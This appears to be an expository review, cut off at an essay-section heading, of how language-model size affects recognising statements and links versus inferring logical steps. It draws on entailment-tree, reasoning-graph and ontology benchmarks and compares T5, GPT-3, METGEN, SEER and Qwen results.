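# Model size and structured reasoning in language models: recognising statements and links versus inferring logical steps

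## The parts of a structured argument and how models are scored on them

Structured reasoning means working from given statements to a conclusion through explicit steps, so that a reader can check which statements were used, how they connect and what kind of inference each step makes. A proof in school geometry has this form, and so does a good explanation of why astronauts carry oxygen if it lists every fact it relies on. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such arguments, and larger models usually produce better ones. But a model can handle one part of an argument well and another badly. It may pick out the right facts but join them in the wrong order, or join them correctly but draw a conclusion that does not follow. The effect of model size should therefore be examined separately for each part.

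### What a language model is, and what makes one larger

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's parameters, and their number is the model's size, or scale. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the network predicts the text badly. Most models predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. T5, a family of Google models that produced the first results on reasoning trees, learned instead to restore missing text. Its developers blanked out 15% of the text in runs of about three tokens and trained the model to fill the gaps (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). The *International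 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the product of pre-training a base model.

Developers make a model larger by adding layers of units or making each layer wider. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models ranging from 125 million parameters in 12 layers to 175 billion in 96 layers.

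Testers rarely use a base model as is. Fine-tuning changes its parameters by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The tester puts some solved examples, usually 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. Reasoning training also changes the parameters, mostly through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of examples to copy. The model writes out long working (its chain of thought), a checker tests whether the final answer is correct, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to correct answers. So a fine-tuned model's score reflects what the model learned from its task examples as well as from pre-training, while a few-shot score reflects the base model more closely.

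### One inference, taken apart

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, a system that builds arguments one step at a time, use an example from school science. In slightly shortened form it runs:

- s1: a planet's mass causes the pull of gravity on that planet
- s2: earth is a kind of planet
- i1: earth's mass causes the pull of gravity on earth

Each line is a statement. The first two, s1 and s2, are premises, and i1 is an intermediate conclusion if the argument continues from there. Planets, earth, mass and gravity are entities, the things the statements are about. The link is the relation from s1 and s2 together to i1. Here the link is support, but links in a debate can also be attacks, where one statement counts against another. The step type is the kind of inference, here substitution, where earth replaces "a planet".

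A reasoning graph represents a structured argument, with statements as nodes and links as arrows from premises to conclusions. An entailment tree is a reasoning graph in which all the arrows lead to one final conclusion, the root, and no statement is a premise in more than one step. Its leaves are the starting facts.

Hong and colleagues work with three step types. In the logical forms below, P and Q stand for properties that a thing may have.

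| Step type | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Every x in class X has P; a is in X; so a has P | Planets and earth, as above |
| Conjunction | x has P; x has Q; so x has both P and Q | Splashing chemicals can harm the eyes; chemicals sometimes splash in experiments; so splashes in experiments can harm the eyes |
| If-then | If x has P, then x has Q; x has P; so x has Q | If one thing requires another, the second is important to the first; star formation requires nuclear fusion; so fusion is important to star formation |

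These types overlap more than their formulas suggest. "Every planet has P" is logically the same claim as "if something is a planet, it has P", so substitution is a special case of if-then, and annotators tell the two apart by how the sentences read. Other researchers divide the steps differently. *Towards Controllable Natural Language Inference through Lexical Inference Types* (2023) reports hand-made labels for 5,134 two-premise steps in eleven categories, and there "if-then" means that the conclusion has an if-then form which neither premise has. That is nearly the reverse of Hong and colleagues' usage, where the conditional is one of the premises. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) also uses "if-then" for steps with a conditional premise, and its categories cover 84% of the steps. An accuracy figure for "if-then steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing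 which labelling scheme was used.

### The entailment-tree task

The steps in all three of those studies come from one dataset, EntailmentBank. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built it from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Each tree leads to a hypothesis, which restates a question and its correct answer as one declarative sentence. A trained annotator picked out relevant facts and typically worked up from them, drawing intermediate conclusions until they reached the hypothesis. A second annotator reviewed every step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole set about 600 paid hours. The dataset has 1,840 trees and 5,881 steps, with an average of 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps per tree. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

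Each step had to reach a conclusion that a person would typically infer, which is a looser standard than proof. Dalvi and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 steps into six categories. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) classes three of the categories as deductive and three as inductive. In an inductive step, the premises make the conclusion reasonable but don't guarantee it. About a third of the sample applied a domain-specific rule. One such step was the inference that horses and rhinoceroses might share an ancestor, based on their shared characteristics.

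The task comes in three settings. In each one the model receives the hypothesis and has to produce the tree.

- **Needed facts only (Task 1).** The input contains exactly the leaves of the annotators' tree. The model has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
- **Distractors (Task 2).** The input also contains 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences, so the model has to choose as well as arrange.
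- **Whole corpus (Task 3).** The facts sit somewhere in a large collection of science and general knowledge, too long for T5 to take in at once. Dalvi and colleagues put a search program in front of the model to fetch 25 sentences.

That search program found only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average. A low score in the third setting may therefore be due more to the search than to the reasoning.

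The model writes its tree as a line of text, with a label for every sentence. For the planet example, the line would show that s1 and s2 entail i1, give the text of the new sentence i1, and continue from i1 to the hypothesis.

### Leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions

An automatic scorer compares the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions of the model's tree with those of the annotators' tree, called the gold tree. For leaves, it checks whether the model used the right starting facts. For steps, it checks whether each conclusion rests on the right inputs, and gives credit only if the labels of those inputs match the gold ones exactly. For intermediate conclusions, it compares the wording of the model's new sentences with the gold ones using BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, and accepts any pair that scores above 0.28. On 300 hand-scored examples, this measure had a sensitivity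 of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so it rejects roughly one good conclusion in eight and accepts one bad one in five.

Each part gets an F1 score, which balances two kinds of error. Precision is the share of what the model predicted that is right, and recall is the share of what is right that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model picks all three needed facts and one distractor, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86. It scores 0 on the stricter all-correct measure, which is 1 only when F1 is 1. An overall all-correct score is 1 only when the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions are all correct.

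Strict scoring can also make steady progress on single steps look like a sudden jump on whole trees. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each step of a three-step tree right, it completes about 13% of the trees. At 90% per step, it completes 73%.

This example shows what the scores reward. It uses s1, s2 and i1 from above and an invented fact s3, "the pull of gravity makes dropped objects fall". The hypothesis H is "earth's mass makes dropped objects fall on earth".

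- Gold tree: s1 + s2 → i1, then i1 + s3 → H.
- Model's tree: s1 + s3 → "a planet's mass makes dropped objects fall on that planet", then that sentence + s2 → H.

Both trees use s1, s2 and s3, so the leaf F1 is 1.0. Before scoring steps, the scorer matches the model's new sentence to a gold sentence by comparing the leaves under each. The model's sentence rests on s1 and s3, and the gold sentence i1 rests on s1 and s2, so they share one leaf out of three. The scorer still pairs them because i1 is the only candidate. The model's steps then have the inputs {s1, s3} and {i1, s2}, while the gold steps have {s1, s2} and {i1, s3}. No steps match, so the step F1 is 0.

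Yet the model's argument is valid. It reasons about planets in general first and brings in earth at the end. Dalvi and colleagues measured this problem by having people rate 50 trees from the easiest setting. The raters accepted 58% as valid, whereas automatic matching had accepted about 35%. The shortfall may differ between models. If larger models more often find a valid arrangement that the annotators did not choose, the automatic score understates their advantage.

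The official scoring code also contained a mistake. Hong and colleagues found that it awarded a perfect mark for intermediate conclusions when precision alone was perfect. For the same 11-billion-parameter model in the easiest setting, the score was first published as 52.9% but is 38.5% in Dalvi and colleagues' revised paper. Comparisons of intermediate-conclusion scores are therefore wrong if they mix old and new figures.

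Despite its name, the step score measures links, because it checks which statements support which conclusion. None of the scores checks the type of step, so a model that chose the wrong kind of inference would lose marks only if its new sentence differed enough from the gold one. The original dataset has no labels for step type, so the scorer could hardly check it. Hong and colleagues had to label 400 training steps by hand and train a classifier to predict the rest. This task can therefore provide evidence on whether larger models recognise links better, but not on whether they choose the right type of logical step.

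### Why the effect of size is hard to isolate

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed more than 200 open research questions in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. One is whether general reasoning reliably improves with scale, and whether anyone could predict the improvement beforehand or show conclusively that there is none. Their concern was safety, since a model may do harm by accident if it reasons badly in unfamiliar situations, or do harm competently if it reasons well but has the wrong aims.

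They knew that larger models scored higher on reasoning tests but called the evidence circumstantial, because test questions may have been in the pre-training text and a larger network has more room to memorise them. GPT-3's developers tried to filter out such overlaps, but a bug left some in. Researchers had also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from size, to mathematical word problems. But developers train their models specially on mathematics, so those laws may not carry over to reasoning in general.

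Models have improved greatly since then. In 2025, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Researchers still dispute how much of this improvement comes from model size. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) concludes that larger models do not fully explain the gains on complex tasks. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists the relationship between scale and reasoning as a critical research question, and reports that mid-sized models trained with specialised data and reinforcement learning often match much larger ones.

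The main obstacle is that size seldom changes alone. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to separate the effect of size from that of data. They fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. More parameters shrink the second term, and more text shrinks the third. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D computations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can increase one only by reducing the other. The best balance is to double the text whenever the model doubles, so developers who follow this advice change both at once. With the same computing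 budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat Gopher, at 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, across a wide range of tests. Comparing the two on size alone would wrongly suggest that larger models perform worse.

Training methods also vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation when the model is used. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger one, makes the effect of size even harder to isolate, because the small model can gain reasoning skills it did not learn in pre-training.

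Some families of models are trained on the same data, so differences in data cannot explain differences in score. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. Such families are scarce, especially outside English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a Chinese family that the researchers had to train themselves, and the largest model in it has only 1.4 billion parameters.

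All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and fewer than two for the largest. Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter. Comparing the GPT-3 models therefore probably understates how much larger models improve when training data grows with model size. The T5 models avoid this problem. They range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters and were all trained on about a trillion tokens, according to *mT5* (2020), so even the largest had around 90 tokens per parameter.

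## Whole reasoning trees and graphs at different model sizes

The closest direct test of how model size affects performance on each part of an argument comes from EntailmentBank, because two research groups ran T5 models of different sizes on it. Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, to write a whole tree in one pass. They called this system EntailmentWriter and also built a version on T5-large, which has 0.77 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues later trained their own T5-large version to compare with METGEN. T5-11B is about 14 times as large as T5-large, and Google pre-trained both on about the same amount of text, so size is the main difference between them. Both models are years old, so how much each part of the score changed with size is more useful than the absolute scores.

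### T5-large against T5-11B

The table gives percentages for the 340 test trees.

| Score | T5-large, run by Hong and colleagues | T5-large, run by Dalvi and colleagues | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With distractors** | | | |
| Leaf F1 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 89.1 |
| Leaves all correct | 35.0 | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| Step F1 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 41.4 |
| Intermediate conclusions all correct | 28.2 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
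| Whole tree correct | 23.2 | 20.9 | 25.6 |
| **Needed facts only** | | | |
| Step F1 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Steps all correct | 38.5 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| Intermediate conclusion F1 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| Whole tree correct | 34.4 | 33.5 | 35.3 |

The larger model was much better than Hong and colleagues' T5-large at finding statements. With distractors in the input, it picked exactly the right leaves for 166 trees instead of 119. It was only slightly better at linking the statements, with a step F1 1.9 points higher and 87 perfect trees instead of 79. It closed about a third of the gap between T5-large's score and a perfect 100 on leaves, and about 3% of that gap on steps.

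The contrast is smaller when the larger model is compared with Dalvi and colleagues' own T5-large run, which scored only 35.5 on steps. The larger model then gains 5.9 points on steps and 4.8 on leaves. Leaves still improve more as a share of the gap to a perfect score (31% against 9%). The two T5-large runs differ by four points on steps, twice the effect of size in Hong and colleagues' comparison, so the step gain with distractors could be anywhere from small to moderate.

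Some of that gain probably doesn't come from better linking. Steps must match exactly, so a model that picks up a distractor or misses a fact also gets no credit for the step. Supplying only the needed facts removes most of this problem. In both comparisons, step F1 then rose by only 1.0 or 1.5 points, and the share of trees with every step right stayed at about 38%. Given the right facts, a model 14 times larger linked them hardly any better. Its conclusions did improve by about four points of F1, but that score is inflated because the scorer counts the final hypothesis as a conclusion and the model receives the hypothesis as input.

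There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, Hong and colleagues copied their T5-11B figures from the first published version of the EntailmentBank paper, before Dalvi and colleagues had corrected the scoring mistake. In that version, the all-correct score for intermediate conclusions with distractors was 53.2, and the corrected figure is 31.5. A reader who missed the footnote in the METGEN paper would think that size had nearly doubled this score, when the real gain is about three points. Second, the test set has only 340 trees, so a whole-tree score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, roughly the whole difference between the two sizes.

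The scorer's rejection of some valid trees may also affect the two sizes differently. Three students who judged trees by hand for Hong and colleagues accepted 46 of 100 that T5-large built from only the needed facts, while Dalvi and colleagues' raters accepted 58% of T5-11B's. The two models' automatic scores are about a point apart. The 12-point gap could be mostly noise, because the samples were small and different people judged different questions, but it fits the suspicion that automatic scoring understates the advantage of larger models.

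Splitting the results by the length of the gold tree shows where T5-11B earned its score. These are Dalvi and colleagues' figures with distractors:

| Steps in gold tree | Trees | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0 | 82.2 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5 | 35.0 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5 | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
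| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

Of the 87 trees that T5-11B got completely right, 69 had a single step. In a one-step tree every leaf leads straight to the hypothesis, so the model only has to choose the right leaves. The whole-tree score therefore mostly measures how well the model finds statements, even at 11 billion parameters. Leaf F1 stays near 88 for trees of three to five steps, while step F1 falls to about a third of its one-step value.

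T5-11B also made mistakes in finding statements. Dalvi and colleagues checked 50 of its imperfect trees by hand. About half had wrong or missing leaves. In one, about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, the model left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, which was needed to conclude that animals are food for them. About a quarter were valid trees that the scorer had marked wrong, and about a fifth had the right leaves joined by invalid steps. In one of these, about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and wrongly concluded that the person outside can see the one inside. Fewer than 5% had correct steps but a wrong intermediate conclusion.

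### METGEN: a separate module for each type of step

Dalvi and colleagues also sampled 100 individual steps from imperfect trees and judged 30% correct. Most of the incorrect steps either repeated one of their premises or used information from elsewhere in the input without citing it. Hong and colleagues built METGEN to prevent both errors. It divides the work between modules that write conclusions and a controller that decides what to combine.

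METGEN has six modules, one for each direction (forwards and backwards) of three step types: substitution, conjunction and if-then. A forward module takes two premises and writes a conclusion. A backward module takes a conclusion and one premise and writes the missing premise. For example, given the conclusion "earth's mass causes the pull of gravity on earth" and the premise "earth is a kind of planet", the backward substitution module should produce the general statement about planets. METGEN can therefore work down from the hypothesis as well as up from the facts. Each module receives only its two input sentences, so it cannot use an uncited fact from elsewhere.

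Hong and colleagues trained the modules on Wikipedia sentences whose grammar fits a step type. For example, they split a sentence about slime molds such as *Physarum polycephalum* into two premises (*Physarum* is a slime mold; slime molds are useful for a certain kind of study) and a conclusion (*Physarum* is useful for that study). They collected about 24,000 sentences for substitution, 443,000 for conjunction and 97,000 for if-then, then fine-tuned the modules on EntailmentBank's own steps. Their classifier assigned the type for most of those steps, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of 275 steps.

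The controller is a much smaller language model, ALBERT, with 0.22 billion parameters. It reads the hypothesis and the facts and works in rounds:

1. It scores each fact for relevance and drops those that score below 0.001. This happens once, at the start.
2. It scores every pair of facts as a possible forward step, and every pairing of the hypothesis with a fact as a possible backward step. It keeps the top 10%.
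3. Modules of every type carry out each of those steps, and each new sentence creates a new state of the argument.
4. The controller scores the states and keeps the best ten for the next round, up to five rounds.

Hong and colleagues trained the controller to rank right choices above wrong ones. For a right step and a wrong step with scores G(right) and G(wrong), the loss is

max(0, G(wrong) − G(right) + 0.1)

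so the controller stops being corrected once the right step leads by at least 0.1.

The compact version of METGEN uses one T5-large for all six modules, with a short prefix giving the step type. With the controller it has 0.99 billion parameters, 9% of T5-11B's. With distractors, it built 27.7% of whole trees correctly, against 25.6% for T5-11B, even though it can only produce steps with two premises, which makes a perfect score impossible on 26% of the test trees. With only the needed facts, its step F1 was 57.7, about six points above T5-11B. With distractors, the two nearly tied on steps (41.3 and 41.4), and METGEN was worse at picking leaves (82.7 against 89.1). Changing the method thus helped with links, which extra size had hardly improved.

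Hong and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time, testing whole trees with distractors and single steps on the 275 labelled ones:

| Modules | Whole tree correct | Single-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One T5-large, step type not named | 25.9 | 76.0 |
| One T5-large, step type named | 27.4 | 78.1 |
| Six T5-base | 27.3 | 78.0 |
| Six T5-large | 28.0 | 81.0 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the module knows the type of step it should perform. Specifying the type added 1.5 points on whole trees, about five trees, and 2.1 points on single steps. The last two rows show the effect of model size within the modules. Moving from T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, to T5-large added 3.0 points on single steps but only 0.7 on whole trees. The researchers also trained the lower pair on the Wikipedia sentences, so the rows are not comparable across pairs. All of these effects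 are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

The single-step test supplies the right premises and the right type of inference, so it shows only that a somewhat larger model carries out a known type of inference somewhat better. It does not measure whether the model can choose the type. When METGEN builds a tree, it tries every type on each pair of statements, and the controller judges the results.

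Student judges found a much larger gap between T5-large and METGEN than the automatic scorer did. In samples of 100 steps from trees built with distractors, they accepted 38% of the steps T5-large wrote in one pass and 70% of METGEN's. A premise was missing from 17% of T5-large's steps and 2% of METGEN's. The judges accepted 26 of 100 whole trees from T5-large and 39 from METGEN, while the automatic scorer accepted 21 and 27. The gain in valid steps is far larger than any in the ablation table, so most of it must come from the design as a whole, particularly from giving each module only its own premises, and not from naming the step type. The judges did not check T5-11B.

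### Reinforcement learning at a fixed size

Two years later, *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gave stronger support to the idea that training can improve links without a larger model. It kept T5-large and trained it with reinforcement learning. One copy of the model chooses which statements to combine next, and a second, unchanged copy writes the conclusion. The first copy starts by imitating the annotators' steps, then builds trees on its own. It receives +1 for a step that matches the gold tree, −1 for a wrong step, and −0.5 for a step that the finished tree doesn't use. The milder penalty leaves it some freedom to explore.

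The new element was how a step receives credit for what follows it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a chain, in which the value of a step at time t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t + 1)

Here r(t) is the step's own reward, V(t + 1) is the predicted total reward from the next moment on, and γ is a discount, set to 0.95. In a tree, the next step in time may belong to a different branch. Since two branches can be built in either order, the chain formula would give the same step different credit depending on which came first. Chen and colleagues replaced V(t + 1) with the value of the step that uses the current step's conclusion, so credit follows the links of the argument.

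| Score | T5-large with SEER | T5-11B in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf F1, with distractors | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| Step F1, with distractors | 56.8 | 41.4 |
| Step F1, needed facts only | 67.6 | 51.5 |
| Whole tree, with distractors | 34.7 | 25.6 |

SEER links statements far better than a one-pass model 14 times the size of SEER's base model, but selects them slightly less well. This is nearly the opposite of the effect of increasing model size.

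Reinforcement learning explains only part of SEER's gain over one-pass T5-large. When Chen and colleagues removed it in the whole-corpus setting, the system still built 9.1% of trees correctly, compared with 12.9% with it and 2.4% for one-pass T5-large. Building the tree one step at a time and using a newer search program also account for some of the gain. In the same setting, GPT-4 with three worked examples in its input got at best 11.0% of trees right, using a method in which it proposes several next steps and votes on them. GPT-4 is vastly larger than T5-large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because SEER was fine-tuned and GPT-4 was prompted. Both also depended on what the search program found. Chen and colleagues traced 58% of SEER's errors in this setting to needed facts that never reached the model, and a larger tree builder would not fix those errors.

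### Reasoning graphs: STREET

EntailmentBank contains only school science and only trees. *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines five kinds of question, each with a full reasoning graph, so one statement can support several conclusions. The questions come from EntailmentBank, two sets of mathematical word problems, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and SCONE, a set of toy worlds in which a list of instructions moves or changes objects. The graphs contain 151,093 steps. A program that traced the toy worlds produced most of them, but annotators spent 1,467 paid hours on 14,730 steps for the mathematics and law school questions. Each question has 7.8 steps on average, more than twice as many as in EntailmentBank.

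A model has to answer the question and produce the graph. An exact-match score accepts a graph only if its structure and the content of its steps match the gold graph. A softer score, graph similarity, counts edits:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one graph into the other) / (nodes + arrows in the larger graph)

In one of the benchmark's examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The gold graph has 13 elements: three starting statements, three steps and seven arrows. A model that omits one arrow but gets everything else right scores 1 − 1/13, or 0.92, on similarity and 0 on exact match. If its final answer is wrong, similarity is 0 however good the rest of the graph is.

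Ribeiro and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-3 with up to five solved examples in the prompt: davinci, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and curie, which OpenAI advertised as the next best. On science questions, curie answered 29.4% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and davinci answered 72.9% correctly. Graph similarity rose from 0.9 for curie to 15.1 for davinci. A wrong answer sets similarity to zero, so some of this rise comes from davinci's higher accuracy. Dividing similarity by accuracy gives a rough idea of graph quality among correctly answered questions, which is about 3 for curie and about 21 for davinci. The larger model therefore produced better graphs as well as better answers, although many of curie's correct answers were probably lucky guesses with no argument behind them.

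That is evidence of a general gain, but it doesn't show which part improved. The similarity score combines statements and links into one number, and the benchmark supplies the needed facts for the science questions, so those questions don't test whether the model can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The two models may also differ in more than size, because the davinci version was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

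Performance also depends heavily on the method. T5-large, fine-tuned on STREET's science questions, scored 93.5% on answers and 44.1 on similarity, far above a davinci model over 200 times its size. On the toy worlds, T5-large produced perfect graphs 60.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for davinci. Davinci got the first step wrong in about 83% of the toy-world failures that the researchers inspected, but it did better than T5-large on the mathematical problems. On the law school puzzles, davinci got 19% right and curie 21%, both no better than guessing, so the larger model had no advantage.

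The gap between answers and graphs was wider for GPT-4, a later model. On 50 of STREET's grade-school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 94% correctly but matched the gold graph in only 10%. Davinci had managed 34.8% and 0.7% on the full test. For mathematics, the scorer treats two steps as the same only if they contain exactly the same set of numbers, so a model that merges two calculations or takes another route fails. GPT-4's low graph score therefore doesn't show that it reached most of its answers by bad reasoning, but the gap does show that accuracy on final answers is a poor guide to how a model scores on structure.

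STREET uses types of reasoning step to describe its data but does not score models on each type. Ribeiro and colleagues sorted 100 steps, 20 from each kind of question, into seven categories. Spatial reasoning made up 41%, arithmetic 20%, and stating the final answer 17%. Only 12% were what they called logical inference, such as concluding that a plant cell contains a nucleus because it is a kind of cell. The rest were paraphrase, algebra and common knowledge. The 12 logical steps would be too few for a useful comparison.

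### Newer tests that score the parts separately

No test found so far scores statements, links and step types separately on models of several sizes, but two recent tests do part of this.

ACL's *The 1st Joint Workshop on Large Language Models and Structure Modeling* (2025) ran a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data. Systems received logic problems, each with a written chain of thought. They had to list the conditions given in the problem, split the reasoning into statements, pair each statement with its evidence, and judge whether the evidence entailed the statement. Teams had only 24 labelled training examples.

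Li, Wan and Sui (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, without any further training. With two or three examples in the prompt, it scored as follows on the final test set:

| Part | F1 |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the problem | 75.3 |
| Statements in the reasoning | 47.3 |
| Statements paired with the right evidence | 20.2 |
| Pairs with the right verdict on entailment | 11.6 |

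As in the EntailmentBank results, finding statements was easier than linking them. The lower rows appear to build on the upper ones. Many pairs had already failed on the statement or the evidence, so the score of 11.6 does not mean that the model's verdicts were wrong almost nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues reported that the model made up evidence, paraphrased the conditions instead of reasoning from them, and mishandled negation. The statement score was only 33.0 on an earlier test set, so these scores depend heavily on the questions.

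The shared task covers statements and links, but systems judge only whether a step is valid, not what type it is. It includes no controlled comparison of model sizes, though its results suggest that training matters. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, won with a pipeline that, by their account, beat models with ten times as many parameters. They had one model label extra data, retrained on those labels in several rounds, and used reinforcement learning to improve the extraction. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, came third with Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples that GPT-4o helped to generate from the original 24.

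The more detailed test, *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), graphs the long reasoning traces that models write out, including their plans, checks and revisions. Each piece of text gets one of eight labels, such as reasoning, planning or assumption, and each link gets one of 14, such as "verify", "support" or "attack". Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in total, and agreed closely. Language models then tried to reproduce the labels. The best scored an F1 of 0.865 on labelling the pieces of text and 0.646 on finding and labelling the links.

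Even among 2026 models, links remain harder than statements. Lee and colleagues got their best text labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash, part of Google's lighter and cheaper line, and their best links from the heavier Gemini 3 Pro. If size explains this, it would conflict with the T5 results, where extra size helped mostly with statements. But the two models belong to different releases, and Google does not publish their sizes. The results also don't separate deduction, calculation and inductive guesses, because the scheme labels all three "infer".

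Lee and colleagues also compared the structure of the reasoning that models of different sizes produce, measuring how often each combination of labels occurs. Two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, differed by 0.083 on a scale where 0 means identical. Their reasoning-trained successors, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 0.010 despite the same gap in size. Reasoning training affected the structure of the reasoning more than a 20-fold difference in size did, but these figures don't measure whether the reasoning was correct.

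## Finding entities, statements and relations in text

On entailment trees, T5-11B beat T5-large mainly at picking the right starting facts and hardly at all at linking them. This suggests that size improves recognition and does little for the rest. If so, larger models should pull ahead steadily on tasks that need only recognition, such as naming the kind of thing a word refers to, marking the statements in an essay or spotting which statement supports which. Experiments on these tasks at several model sizes only partly support this.

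### Sorting terms into an ontology

An ontology is a formal catalogue of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. Building one by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of the work. Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, tested 13 models on three of those parts. In a made-up medical example, a model would assign the term "aspirin" to the class "painkiller", decide whether a painkiller is a kind of drug, and decide whether some other relation, such as "treats", holds between two classes.

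All the models worked from the same material. A search program fetched the ten ontology entries closest in meaning to the question, and the model answered from those, with no solved examples to copy. Seven of the models belong to Qwen3.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Five of these are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, and range from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their "size" can mean either the total or the active part. These are F1 scores on MatWerk, a materials science ontology:

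| Model | Parameters (billions) | Terms to classes | "Is a kind of" | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 25.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 36.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 58.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 (10 active) | 39.4 | 23.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 76.2 | 36.8 | 14.8 |

Within the dense family, assigning terms to classes improved most with model size, entirely because precision rose. Judging by the scores, the smallest model gave 203 answers for the 29 test terms, including all 29 correct ones, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave 57 answers, of which 25 were correct. On one biomedical ontology, all nine Qwen models had the same recall, 48 terms out of 53, probably because the search program never retrieved the right class for the other five.

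A model that judges more strictly can miss correct answers. On a second biomedical ontology, moving from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised F1 by four points, but the larger model found the right class for only 10 of 19 terms, compared with 18 for the smaller one. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's newer models, gave only one answer on this ontology. It was correct, so precision was 100%, but recall was 5%.

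Identifying the "is a kind of" links that make up a taxonomy required larger models. Dense models below 9 billion parameters stayed under 9% F1 on every ontology, and clear gains came only at 27 billion and above. Recall again stayed flat or fell as models grew. Even with GPT-5.5, about 70% of the proposed links on MatWerk were wrong. All models did poorly on other relations. The best score on any ontology was 19.5%, and on the most abstract ontology, which covers materials data, F1 rose only from 1.2% to 1.3% between 0.8 and 122 billion parameters. However, the test sets for these relations are tiny, with only 12 cases in MatWerk.

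The 122-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 27-billion one on terms but higher on taxonomy. Babaei Giglou and colleagues suggest that assigning terms depends on active parameters and taxonomy on total capacity, but their own figures make that doubtful. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 19.0 on MatWerk's taxonomy, while its Qwen3.6 successor of the same size scored 11.1. Release mattered as much for terms. Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 36.6, compared with 58.1 for Qwen3.5 at the same size, a drop nearly as large as the gain from tripling the size of the older model.

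### Statements and links in essays

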